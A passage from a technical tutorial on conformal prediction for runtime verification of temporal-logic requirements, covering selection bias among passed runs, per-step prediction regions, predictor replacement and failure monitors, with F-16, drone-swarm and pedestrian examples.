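The share of passed flights that violate the requirement can reach the 25% limit. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 flights have accurate forecasts but are too low to pass. The other 200 have a lowest predicted altitude of 780 metres, so they all pass with a score of 30. The forecast is right for 150 of these, but the remaining 50 have a fault that doesn't yet show in the altitude readings, and they sink to 745 metres. Their prediction errors are 35 metres, which exceeds the bound of 22. The bound therefore holds in 950 of the 1,000 flights, the guaranteed 95%, but 50 of the 200 passed flights violate the requirement.

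Real predictors may be more or less accurate than average on the runs that pass. If high, steady flights are easy to forecast, few of their forecasts will be wrong. But choosing runs for their high predicted scores also favours those whose forecasts are too optimistic. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a case from drug discovery, where a model predicts which compounds will be active. The failure probability was 1%, yet more than 30% of the predictions were wrong among the compounds that looked promising.

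The guarantee is also less useful when violations are rare. If only 3% of flights drop below 750 metres, a verifier that passes every flight without checking it meets the 5% guarantee. The guarantee is informative only when δ is well below the system's ordinary rate of violations. For a system that fails once in a thousand runs, this requires well over 999 calibration runs.

### Bounds that fit the run in progress

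Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each observed part separately, so that the 5% applied to this flight with these altitude readings. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this with a finite bound, because two flights almost never have identical readings and so there are no recorded errors for exactly this situation. The available remedies provide weaker guarantees.

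One option is to define the error so that it is comparable across flights. If forecasts are typically 5 metres off in calm air and 20 metres off in turbulence, a single bound C of 22 metres is needlessly strict in calm air and too lenient in turbulence. The engineers can instead divide each error by the size expected from the observed part of the flight. If C for these ratios is 1.5, the verifier requires a margin of 7.5 metres in calm air and 30 metres in turbulence. The rank argument applies unchanged, provided that the engineers decide how to estimate the expected size before they calibrate. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) proposes choosing the error definition for which the bound needed in each situation is closest to the overall bound.

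Another approach gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) reviews these local methods, including one by Hore and Barber (2025). Their method keeps the exact average guarantee and adds a randomised form of the conditional one. The review also finds that there is no scalable, quantitative way to compare how well local methods work in individual situations.

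These remedies adapt the bound to the flight, but neither promises anything about the group of flights that passed.

### Calibrating on runs that would also pass

Statisticians disagree about whether a guarantee should apply to all cases or to the selected ones. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), which reviews this problem for estimated quantities such as averages, argues for the selected ones. That argument seems strong for a runtime verifier, because the operator relies on the bound mainly when a run has passed.

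Jin and Ren developed a method for this. Selection spoils the rank argument because the new run has passed and most calibration runs would not have, so they are no longer interchangeable. The remedy is to compare the new run only with calibration runs that would have passed in its place. For the direct method, it works like this:

1. Calculate C from all the calibration runs and check whether the new run passes.
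2. If it does, let each calibration run in turn trade places with the new run, and keep those that would then pass too. Trading places can shift C slightly, and the method allows for this.
3. Take the errors of the runs that remain and find a second bound from them with the same formula for p.

If 20 of 99 calibration flights would pass, p is ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the second bound is the largest of their errors. In the example with the hidden fault, a quarter of the flights that would pass have an error of 35 metres, so the largest error is almost certainly 35. The lower limit on the true score is then 30 − 35 = −5, so the verifier withdraws its confirmation.

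Keeping only the runs that pass leaves less data for calibration. If a fifth of them pass, the F-16's 5,680 calibration flights shrink to about 1,136, which is plenty. The car's 200 runs shrink to 40, which is enough for a failure probability of 5% but not for 1%.

The selection step in one of Jin and Ren's experiments closely resembles a pass verdict. They predicted how long patients would stay in intensive care and selected those whose predicted upper limit was below 6 days. With 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing, the ordinary limits failed too often among the selected patients when the chosen failure probability was small. The recalibrated limits met their target. In some of their drug experiments, the ordinary limits were too cautious for the selected cases, so the correction can also tighten a limit.

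The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a similar result by counting only the selected calibration cases in the ranking. Such proofs require that the selection not depend on the order of the calibration data. The order does matter if, for example, an operator passes a flight only when its predicted score is among the best fifth of the previous 50 flights. A 2025 method called EXPRESS handles some such rules, but its bounds can be infinite.

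Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, handle any such rule by putting the recorded runs and the new one in many random orders and keeping the orders in which the last run would have been selected. They then rank the new run's error among the errors of those last runs. The guarantee is exact even with a limited number of shuffles. They tested the method on drug data and simulations. It applies to a series of separate flights, but repeated checks during a single flight overlap in time and need a different treatment.

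### Limiting the share of wrong passes

A simpler repair would be to choose δ using the limit δ/P(passes). If about 20% of runs pass and at most 5% of these may violate the requirement, the engineers can set δ to 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. But a smaller δ raises C, so fewer runs pass and the engineers have to lower δ again.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) finds the balance automatically for a group of runs checked together, such as a fleet of drones. Each run gets a p-value, the smallest δ at which it would pass. In the worked example, a predicted score of 30 passes at 4%, where C is 25, but not at 3%, where C is 31, so its p-value is 0.04. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses, then finds the largest number k such that the k-th smallest p-value is at most k/m times the permitted share of wrong passes, where m is the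 number of runs. The k runs with the smallest p-values pass. If 40 of 200 drones pass and the permitted share is 5%, each of those 40 has a p-value of at most 0.01.

*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that these p-values are too conservative, so the procedure is likely to miss many runs that should pass. It proposes a selection rule based on likelihood ratios instead.

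Neither procedure helps with a single aircraft. When m is 1, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule passes the run if its p-value is at most 5%, which is the same as the direct method. The share of wrong passes counts as zero when nothing passes, so its average is the probability that the run passes and violates.

Recalibrating on passed runs does apply to a single aircraft, but the second bound is valid for the whole set of runs that pass the first check. If the verifier then confirms only those whose new lower limit is positive, it has selected again, and the confirmed runs may be worse than the rest.

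The engineers can avoid this regress by fixing the complete pass rule, applying it to fresh recorded flights and counting how many of the flights that pass violate the requirement. Clopper–Pearson bounds turn such counts into confidence limits. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues describe these bounds as a tool for verifying a system before deployment, and they work equally well when applied only to flights that pass. If 59 fresh flights pass and none violates the requirement, the violation rate among passed flights is below 5% with 95% confidence. If one flight in five passes, collecting those 59 takes about 300 recordings. Like every bound in this family, this one holds only while new flights resemble the recorded ones.

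## Bounding each future state to show what may fail and when

When a predicted score is too low to pass, the direct method gives the operator the score but no explanation. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the formula G[0,5] F[0,3](x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0), which requires two signals to be non-negative together within three steps of every moment. Their example scores −1, but the operator has to inspect the signals to see that x causes the violation by staying negative for the first four steps. At runtime, part of each signal is a forecast, so an operator who inspects them closely could still identify the wrong cause.

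Lindemann and colleagues therefore also proposed an indirect method. It bounds the forecasting error at each future step, then calculates the worst score that errors within those bounds allow. The intermediate results show which predicate may fail and at which step.

### A range for every altitude

For each calibration flight, the engineers measure the distance between every future state and its forecast. They rank the flights' errors as in the direct method, but separately for each step, which gives one radius per step. The prediction region for a step is the ball of that radius around the forecast state. If the predictor forecasts only altitude, the ball is a range of altitudes.

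In the six-altitude example, the last three altitudes are forecasts. Suppose the radii are 9, 18 and 45 metres:

| Step | τ0 + 3 | τ0 + 4 | τ0 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast altitude (m) | 764 | 771 | 790 |
| Radius (m) | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| Lowest altitude in the region (m) | 755 | 753 | 745 |
| Worst margin above 750 (m) | 5 | 3 | −5 |

The smallest measured margin is 29 metres, so the worst score for the whole formula is −5 and the verifier does not confirm the formula. The forecast is lowest at τ0 + 3, but the only step at risk is τ0 + 5, where the forecast is highest and least certain. A negative worst margin means a violation is possible, though it may be unlikely.

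### The worst value of a predicate

For a minimum-altitude requirement, the worst value is the forecast margin minus the radius. In general, the verifier has to find the smallest value of the predicate's function h in the ball. If h is convex, any local minimum is also global, so a standard solver finds this value efficiently.

For other functions, Lindemann and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much h can change per unit of distance. The worst value is then at least

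h(forecast) − L × radius

This takes one subtraction, but the result can be lower than the true worst value.

For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, h is the distance between them minus 0.5. If only the pedestrian's position is uncertain, L is 1. A forecast distance of 3 metres and a radius of 1.8 metres then give a worst value of 3 − 0.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, which is positive, so the robot stays far enough away.

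Lindemann and colleagues give the constant L for this predicate as one, which is correct only if one of the two positions is certain. If a single ball covers the errors in both positions together, L is √2, because errors in the robot's position and the pedestrian's position can both reduce the distance between them. The worst value is then 2.5 − 1.8√2, or about −0.05. Using L = 1 here would confirm a separation that the error bound doesn't support.

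Distance is a convex function, so a solver could also handle this example. The two approaches give different results when the ball is large. With only the pedestrian's position uncertain and a radius of 4 metres, the Lipschitz formula gives −1.5, but the exact worst value is −0.5 because a distance can't be less than zero.

### From predicates to the whole formula

The verifier then scores the formula by the usual rules, but uses the worst-case values instead of the predicted ones. The result is a lower bound on the true score. The proof is by induction, starting from the predicates and working outwards.

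Suppose that every future state lies in its ball. Each predicate's worst-case score then equals its true score at observed steps. At future steps, it is no higher than the true score, because the true state is one of the states in the ball. The operators "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these scores only by taking minimums and maximums, and lowering the inputs to a minimum or maximum can't raise the result. The worst-case score of the whole formula is therefore a lower limit on its true score. The states all lie in their balls with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the lower limit holds with at least that probability.

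The induction fails at "not", which turns a lower limit into an upper one, so the formula must first be in positive normal form.

The lower limit can be looser than the balls require. For example, the rule "altitude at least 750 or at most 760" always holds, and its score never drops below 5. With a forecast of 755 and a radius of 10, however, the method returns −5 because it finds the worst value of each half of the rule separately. The first half scores −5 at an altitude of 745 and the second scores −5 at 765, although the aircraft can't be at both. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues accept this looseness because finding the worst score over all the balls jointly is generally a hard optimisation problem.

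### What one bound per step costs

The proof requires all the radii to hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues divide the total failure probability δ equally among the H future steps, so each radius fails with probability at most δ/H. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, which is δ.

Dividing the failure probability δ across H steps requires far more data. Calibration takes at least (1 − δ)/δ runs for a failure probability of δ, and this minimum rises to H/δ − 1 when δ is replaced with δ/H. For a failure probability of 5% and 200 steps, each radius may fail with a probability of only 0.025%, so the engineers need at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

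The F-16 study had 5,680 calibration flights, enough to give finite radii but too few to exclude outliers. The rank p is 5,680, so the radius at each step is the largest error among the calibration flights at that step, and one unusual flight can determine it. The direct method, by contrast, disregards the largest 5% of errors. Using the second-largest error at each step would require 7,999 calibration flights.

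Lindemann and colleagues tested these radii on the same 100 flights as the direct method. No flight with a positive worst-case score later violated the requirement. But the radii grew with the number of steps ahead, and the worst-case scores were further below the true scores than the direct method's lower limits.

The indirect method was not tried on the simulated car. With 200 calibration runs and a failure probability of 5%, its radii are finite for at most 10 steps, and collecting thousands more drives would have taken too long because CARLA runs in real time.

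Dividing δ is also wasteful, because forecasting errors tend to persist from one step to the next. Boole's inequality adds the failure probabilities as if each failure happened on a different run. If a forecast leaves its range at 20 consecutive steps, the sum counts that one bad run 20 times.

### One score per run

The remedy is to give each run a single score that covers all its steps. The simplest score is the largest error at any step, but that error would nearly always occur at a late step. In the altitude example, the first forecast might then get the same radius as the last, perhaps 36 metres, although it is seldom more than a few metres off.

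The engineers therefore divide each error by a typical size for its step before taking the maximum:

score = largest value of (error at step τ) / α(τ) over all future steps

Applying conformal prediction once to these scores gives a bound C, and the radius at each step is C × α(τ). If the score is at most C, every state lies within its step's radius of the predicted state. This method does not divide the failure probability among the steps, so 19 calibration runs are again enough for a 5% failure probability, whatever the horizon.

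Zhao and colleagues set α(τ) to the largest error at step τ in a separate set of recordings. Suppose these values are 9, 18 and 45 metres for the three altitudes. If a calibration flight has errors of 3, 9 and 18 metres, dividing them by these values gives 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and the flight's score is the largest ratio, 0.5. If the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.8, multiplying each α(τ) by 0.8 gives radii of 7.2, 14.4 and 36 metres. The worst margins become 6.8, 6.6 and 4 metres, so the flight that previously received no verdict now passes.

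The guarantee holds for any positive values of α, because C compensates for poor ones. Poor values only make some regions larger than necessary. The separate recordings can be the predictor's training data, as long as they include no calibration runs.

In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) chose the weights by optimisation. They multiplied each error by a weight, required the weights to add up to one, and searched for the weights that made C smallest on the separate recordings. The exact problem contains yes-or-no variables that record which step produced each maximum. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that dropping these variables does not change the smallest achievable C. In their pedestrian study, dropping them cut the average solving time from 0.53 to 0.21 seconds.

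They compared the optimised weights with dividing δ, at a target of 95%:

| Forecast | Steps | Runs with all states in their regions, δ divided | The same, optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian positions | 20 | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 99.3% | 95.3% |

Coverage above the target means the regions are larger than necessary. The optimised weights shrank them more for the pedestrians than for the aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the prediction errors for pedestrians, which had a longer tail of rare, very large values. Dividing δ puts each radius far into that tail.

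Recordings used for the weights cannot also be used for calibration. Cleaveland and colleagues set aside 100, 200 or 400 of their 1,000 F-16 recordings for the weights. Using more made the regions slightly smaller but raised the standard deviation of the coverage from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

The simple weights may be good enough. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues repeated the pedestrian experiment 500 times with both simple and optimised weights, using 50 recordings to set the weights and 596 for calibration. Coverage averaged 94.6% with both. The optimised weights gave the smallest regions but took 0.08 seconds to compute instead of 0.0002. According to the survey, that time may rise steeply with longer horizons or more recordings.

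### Errors in the state or in the predicate

A ball extends equally far in every direction. If the state consists of altitude in feet and speed in feet per second, a ball large enough to cover an altitude error of 40 feet also allows for a speed error of 40 feet per second, even if the speed forecasts are excellent.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors in the predicates instead. For each predicate and future step, they subtract the true value of h from the predicted one and divide by a typical size. The largest result is the run's score. At runtime, the lower limit for each predicate is its predicted value minus C times that typical size, so they don't have to search a ball. Because the errors are signed, a forecast that puts the aircraft too low enlarges a ball but doesn't raise the bound on the altitude predicate.

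Both versions exceeded the 80% target in an F-16 example with a minimum height of 60 feet and five forecast steps, but the version based on predicate errors came closer to the target.

Regions built from state errors don't depend on the requirement, so the same balls work for every formula about the same states and steps. If all the states lie in their balls, the lower limits for all these formulas hold simultaneously, so an engineer can check ten requirements without dividing δ by ten. The balls also bound each predicate from above. If the whole range of altitudes at some step lies below 750 metres, the verifier can confirm a violation from the same calibration, whereas the direct method needs a second bound with its own share of δ.

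A calibration based on predicate errors has to be repeated for a new predicate, but not for a new threshold. Raising the minimum from 750 to 900 metres, for example, changes the predicted and true margins by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

### Regions that aren't balls

Balls also fit badly when the future has distinct alternatives. If a pedestrian may turn left or right, a single ball that contains both paths also contains the space between them, where the pedestrian is unlikely to go. *TRACE* (2026) makes this criticism of all fixed shapes. A common alternative is to draw many sample futures from a generative model and put a small ball around each, but *TRACE* finds that the resulting regions are often fragmented and depend on which samples were drawn. *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression* (2025) describes a compromise that sorts the errors into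 clusters and fits a convex shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, to each.

Unions of a few convex shapes suit a verifier because it can find the worst value of a convex predicate in each shape and take the lowest. For an arbitrary region there may be no efficient way to find the worst value, so Lindemann and colleagues recommend simpler shapes in their survey.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) builds such unions from zonotopes, which are symmetric convex bodies with flat faces. In tests on five pedestrian scenes, the zonotope unions, a single box and a union based on a mixture model all reached about 90% coverage. The zonotope unions were the smallest on four scenes. On one of these, their volume was 9.5 orders of magnitude below that of the box, but because the regions have 24 dimensions, this is equivalent to shrinking every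 side by a factor of only 2.5. On the fifth scene, the mixture model's regions were smaller than the zonotope unions by 3.5 orders of magnitude.

An obstacle's shape matters as well as the error's. *SCORE* (2026), which concerns flight in enclosed spaces, points out that convex regions around obstacles with hollows rule out free space the aircraft could use.

Most of these methods fit the shape on separate data, as the weighted scores do. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses several shape parameters and calibrates them in one optimisation on all the calibration data. In its experiments, coverage varied less from one calibration set to the next than it did with split data. But its guarantee on average coverage requires more runs for each free parameter, at least q/δ − 1 for q parameters. If the engineers leave all 200 radii free at a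 failure probability of 5%, they need 3,999 runs, the same number as when they divide δ. If they make the radius grow linearly over time, the only parameters are a starting size and a slope, and 39 runs are enough.

### Several agents

For a drone swarm or a group of pedestrians, the maximum also runs over the agents:

score = largest value of (error of agent n at step τ) / α(τ, n) over all future steps and agents

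Each agent has its own typical error at each step, so an erratic pedestrian can have large regions without the other agents' regions growing in proportion. Adding agents can still raise C, because the largest error is then taken over more agents. If a requirement concerns only one drone, the engineers can leave the others out of the score, as Zhao and colleagues did for one of their requirements.

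This method needs fewer calibration runs than dividing δ, and the difference grows with the number of agents. Zhao and colleagues simulated up to 10 drones over 70 future steps with a failure probability of 20%. For 10 drones, dividing δ among 700 radii, one for each drone and step, would require 3,499 calibration runs, whereas they used 500.

They also measured computing times, leaving out the time for the forecasts themselves:

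| Method | Calibration, 5 drones (s) | Calibration, 10 drones (s) | One check, 5 drones (s) | One check, 10 drones (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 | 47.0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Indirect, state errors | 0.09 | 0.18 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Indirect, predicate errors | 11.4 | 22.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

State errors are quick to calibrate because no formula is involved, but each check then solves an optimisation problem for every predicate, drone and step. Much of that time seems avoidable because every predicate in this requirement has a Lipschitz constant of one, so subtracting the radius from each forecast value would give a valid lower bound almost instantly.

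Spatial requirements need an extra precaution. The swarm's formula requires a low-flying drone within a relay route of 30 metres, and the lengths of the links between drones also depend on future positions. Zhao and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the formula's score can't fall if no predicate's value falls. Suppose the forecast distance between two drones is 28 metres and each position may be off by 3 metres. The true distance could be 34 metres, which would put the second drone out of reach even if its height is as predicted, and the lower limit on the score would be too high.

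The verifier can close this gap by using regions for the positions. For a "somewhere" requirement, it can count a drone as reachable only if the route is short enough for all positions in the regions. For an "everywhere" requirement, it has to include every drone that might be within reach.

### Choosing between the methods

The direct method is the better choice if the operator needs only a verdict. It needs little data whatever the horizon, and its lower limit is tighter because it allows only for errors that change the score. Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods in their survey, using the F-16 with constraints on altitude and speed. Although the indirect method used normalised scores and so didn't have to divide δ, its coverage was far above the 95% target and its lower limits were looser than the direct method's.

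The indirect method gives looser limits, but it is worth using when a pilot or planning program will act on the cause of a possible failure. "Altitude may fall below 750 in the last half second" calls for a different response from "speed may be too high near the ground". All the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can pick out the most worrying one without weakening the guarantee.

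A system can also run both methods, using the direct one to decide whether a flight passes and, if it doesn't, the indirect one to show what may fail and when. The direct method can use the entire allowed failure probability if the indirect results serve only as a diagnosis. But if a planner also relies on the indirect method's regions for safety, the two methods have to split that probability, for example 2.5% each from a total of 5%.

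## Replacing the predictor: what to redo, and how the verdicts change

Both the direct and indirect methods use only the predictor's forecasts. Engineers can therefore replace the F-16's LSTM with a transformer or a physics model and keep the requirement, the recordings and the verifier's code, but not the error bound. If the bound C is 22 metres for the LSTM and the new predictor is often 40 metres too optimistic, a predicted score of 30 no longer justifies a pass.

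### The replacement procedure

1. Fix the new predictor, including its inputs and all processing of the data. Check that it forecasts every quantity in the formula, in the right units and over the full horizon.
2. Run it on calibration recordings that played no part in building it, cut at the same step as before.
3. Recompute the bound for every requirement. The check that confirms violations needs its own new bound. For the indirect method, the typical error at each step also changes, so the engineers first estimate it again from separate recordings.
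4. Test the predictor and the bound on fresh runs. With 5,680 calibration flights, 1,000 fresh flights and a target of 95%, chance seldom moves the coverage by more than 1.5 percentage points. A result of 91% would point to a mistake.
5. Deploy the new predictor and its bounds together. Keep the old set too, in case the new predictor has to be withdrawn.

Engineers can reuse the old calibration recordings if the new predictor is independent of them, which means the recordings influenced neither its training nor its design. If engineers study the LSTM's worst calibration errors and design the new predictor to avoid them, it will probably do better on those flights than on new ones.

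### What voids the guarantee

Calibrating on the flights used to train the predictor makes the bound too small. If a network had memorised those flights, the bound would be zero. A team that buys a large pretrained model can make this mistake unknowingly, because the model's training data may include the public recordings the team uses for calibration.

Any update after calibration creates a new predictor. This includes retraining on last month's flights, compressing the network for the onboard computer, changing the filter that smooths the altitude readings, and letting a network keep learning from one flight to the next. Adaptation within a flight doesn't create a new predictor if it follows a fixed rule and the calibration flights go through the same adaptation. For example, an ARIMA model refitted to the observed part of each flight is still one fixed function from observed part to forecast.

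The failure probability must stay fixed too. An engineer who finds C too large at 5% might switch to 10%, but *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that choosing the level after seeing the result voids the guarantee. One remedy is to choose the level using a separate set of recordings.

A less obvious mistake is to calibrate several predictors on the same runs and deploy the one with the best bound. Some bounds are too small because the calibration set happened to contain few bad forecasts, and the choice favours exactly those. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, give a lower limit on the coverage that remains. For M predictors and K independent calibration runs, it is

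1 − δ + (1 − δ)/K − (√(ln(2M)/2) + 1/3) / √K

With three predictors and a target of 95%, the formula guarantees 93.3% coverage given the F-16's 5,680 calibration flights, but only 86.4% given the simulated car's 200 runs. The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller. Liang and colleagues chose among 400 models of protein data with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90%. They measured 88.1% coverage, while the formula guarantees 80.5%.

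Choosing the model with half of the 500 cases and calibrating with the other half restored coverage to 90.2% and made the intervals about 6% wider. Liang and colleagues also developed a method that needs no split. It includes the new case when choosing the model, so that the new case and the calibration cases influence the choice equally. This method gave 89.9% coverage, with slightly narrower intervals than splitting. But the chosen model can differ from case to case, so an aircraft would have to carry several predictors. Splitting is simpler when recordings are plentiful.

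### A valid bound that says nothing about the flight

A predictor that always returns the same altitudes passes every test of validity. Suppose its lowest altitude is always 900 metres, so that the predicted score is always 150 (ignoring the current altitude, which the verifier measures). With 99 calibration flights and a failure probability of 5%, C is the 95th smallest value of 150 minus the true score, which is 150 minus the fifth-lowest true score. If that fifth-lowest score is 12, C is 138 and the lower limit for every new flight is 150 − 138 = 12.

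All flights pass, including one already diving towards the ground. The guarantee still holds, because about 95% of flights have a true score of at least 12. If the fifth-lowest true score were −3, no flight would pass.

The choice of constant does not change the lower limit. A predictor that always returns 800 metres has a predicted score of 50 and a C of 38, so its lower limit, the predicted score minus C, is again 12. When errors are signed, a smaller C therefore does not prove that a predictor is better. Engineers should compare the lower limits and check how closely they follow the true scores from flight to flight.

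### An LSTM, a CNN and a transformer on the same swarm

Zhao and colleagues compared three predictors in their drone-swarm simulation: the LSTM from their other experiments, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a transformer. A CNN applies small filters along the sequence, and a transformer weighs all parts of the sequence against one another. The comparison used five drones, and each network forecast steps 51 to 120. The requirement for one drone was to avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach its goal and keep its relay route to the observer.

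The calibration used 500 runs and allowed a failure probability of 30%, so the coverage target was 70%. The 100 test runs came from a slightly slower swarm, and the bounds included a correction for this change.

| Predictor | Forecast errors | Coverage, direct method | Coverage, both indirect versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | close to the CNN's | 78% | 100% |
| CNN | slightly smaller than the LSTM's | 69% | 100% |
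| Transformer | largest and most variable | 87% | 100% |

The transformer's 87% coverage is far above the target because its bound was larger than necessary, so its higher coverage does not make it the better predictor. In the plots of Zhao and colleagues, the transformer's errors in the predicted score are more spread out, and its lower limits are so cautious that they hardly reflect the true scores of individual runs. The CNN's 69% is not worrying, because a percentage measured on 100 runs typically varies by four or five points by chance.

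The transformer also had the largest bounds with the indirect method. The LSTM had smaller bounds than the CNN, although the CNN's forecasts were slightly better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the typical errors they used to scale each step. A small gain in average accuracy may therefore not tighten the bound, which depends on the larger errors and on how the engineers scale them.

The results support the paper's conclusion that a clearly worse predictor makes the verdicts more cautious. They don't show how the three architectures rank in general, because there was only one experiment per predictor.

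### What to measure

Coverage is the share of runs in which the error stays within its bound. It tests the calibration, but four other measures show whether the verifier is useful:

- the share of runs given a verdict, whether a pass or a confirmed violation
- missed violations, which are runs that pass and then violate the requirement
- false alarms, which are runs with a confirmed violation that turn out to satisfy the requirement
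- warning time, from the alarm to the first state that breaks the requirement.

Papers use some of these terms differently. One group of researchers uses "false positive" to mean an unsafe state that the monitor classifies as safe, while another uses it to mean a needless alarm.

Suppose engineers test three predictors on the same 1,000 fresh flights, 20 of which drop below 750 metres. For each predictor, the verifier runs one check for safety and one for violations, each with a failure probability of 2.5%. These invented results are all consistent with valid bounds:

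| | Old predictor | New predictor | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, both bounds | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.1% |
| Passed: safe / violating flights | 620 / 2 | 810 / 7 | 980 / 20 |
| No verdict: safe / violating flights | 352 / 6 | 164 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Alarm: safe / violating flights | 8 / 12 | 6 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Share given a verdict | 64.2% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Missed violations, of 20 | 10% | 35% | 100% |
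| False alarms, of 980 safe flights | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Median warning time | 1.2 s | 0.8 s | none |

The new predictor settles many more flights and raises fewer false alarms, but it also misses more violations and gives less warning. This could happen if it forecasts ordinary flights very accurately, which shrinks the bound, but predicts too high an altitude for the few flights that sink. Whether to replace the old predictor depends on how much harm a missed violation would do and whether 0.8 seconds of warning is enough time to pull up.

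The comparison is uncertain because only 20 flights violated the requirement. The 95% confidence interval for missed violations runs from about 1% to 32% for the old predictor and from 15% to 59% for the new one. Narrowing these intervals requires more violating flights, which engineers usually have to simulate. If they use this test to choose a predictor, they need a new set of flights to measure the chosen predictor's performance without bias.

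Warning time is meaningful only alongside the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run gives the longest possible warning. *FailureSpot* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, therefore plots the detector's accuracy against its average time of first detection and marks when the failures actually began.

### A guarantee for the violating runs

When violations are rare, a verifier can reach its coverage target and still miss all of them. *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity* (Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues, 2025) therefore calibrates separately on satisfying and violating runs.

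The same idea works with the direct method. The engineers compute the bound with the usual formula for p, but use only the errors of calibration flights that violated the requirement. The error of a new violating flight then falls within this bound with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, the flight's lower limit is no higher than its true score, which is negative, so the flight doesn't pass. On average, the method therefore misses at most 5% of violating flights. The engineers need at least 19 violating flights for this, or about 950 recordings if 2% of flights violate the requirement.

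Such a bound may also make most verdicts uncertain. In a simulation with two cooperating agents and an adversary, Cairoli and colleagues monitored whether all three kept a safe distance. Separate calibration cut wrong verdicts from 4% to 0.5% but raised uncertain ones from 27% to 60%. When they predicted the margin in time instead of distance, violating examples were so scarce that every verdict became uncertain.

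### Monitors trained for one requirement

A network can predict the score directly instead of forecasting a trajectory and then scoring it. This approach began with neural predictive monitoring, which trains a classifier to predict whether a system will reach an unsafe state. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) extended it to robustness scores and to systems that behave randomly.

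A requirement-specific monitor has its clearest advantage when behaviour is random. Suppose a drone will pass a building on the left or on the right, with equal probability. A network that forecasts the average path predicts a path through the building, so the predicted score is negative although both real futures are safe. Calibration keeps the guarantee valid, but the verifier can't make good use of such a forecast. A network trained on the scores doesn't have to predict a path, and learns that both futures score well.

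Cairoli and colleagues train a small network to predict a low, a middle and a high quantile of the score from the current state. If 5% of futures score below the low quantile and 5% above the high one, the range between them contains 90%. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows this range until it contains the required share of scores. The verdict is safe if the whole range is above zero, unsafe if it is all below zero, and undecided if it includes zero. The network runs in microseconds on a graphics processor.

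The test systems included anaesthesia control, a heated tank, buildings with up to eight rooms and networks of up to six genes. In the paper's main tables, at most 5.5% of verdicts were wrong. For most systems, fewer than 10% were uncertain. The calibrated range for the heated tank was about 6% wider than the range that contained 90% of the simulated scores.

A monitor can also predict time robustness, the number of steps by which a run could shift before its verdict changes. This measures how close a failure is, and so how much time remains to intervene.

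The drawback is the work of building a monitor for each requirement. For every training state, Cairoli and colleagues simulated 50 futures, which requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state, whereas flight recordings contain only one future for each state. Simulation took up to about 20 hours, and training took between half an hour and six hours.

Combining existing monitors avoids some of this work. To monitor "A and B", Cairoli and colleagues take the smaller of the two low quantiles and the smaller of the two high ones, then recalibrate. This worked about as well as training a new network. The method covers "and" and "or" but not "always" or "eventually".

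They also propose merging the two calibrated ranges and state that the result keeps the original 90% coverage, which isn't true in general. Suppose two rooms each have an independent 10% chance of overheating, and each room's range covers only its normal scores. Both rooms are normal in only 81% of cases, and in the other 19% the smaller score lies outside both ranges. Merged ranges guarantee only 80% coverage, although coverage stayed above 90% in the paper's experiments.

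A trajectory predictor that generates many futures has some advantages of both approaches. In *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) train such a generator once and compute the score quantiles from its samples. They accept that a network built for one requirement may be more accurate, but their generator needs only recalibration when the requirement changes.

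### Monitors that read the predictor's internal signals

A neural network's internal values may show signs that a forecast is unreliable, but a black-box verifier can't use them because it checks only the output. A forecast of 780 metres looks the same whether the network was trained on a thousand similar flights or none, though the values in its hidden layers may differ.

Most recent work of this kind concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *VLA-Scope* (2026) distinguishes detectors that use the robot's actions from those that use the model's internal features, and its own method uses both. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the internal features. It uses successful runs to set an alarm threshold that varies over time, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs triggers an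 alarm.

That guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Conversely, the direct method's safety check limits missed violations but not the number of safe runs that don't receive a pass.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its threshold. One score measures how unusual the model's internal features are, and the other measures how much successive action plans disagree. Using both can catch more kinds of failure, but it also produces the false alarms of both.

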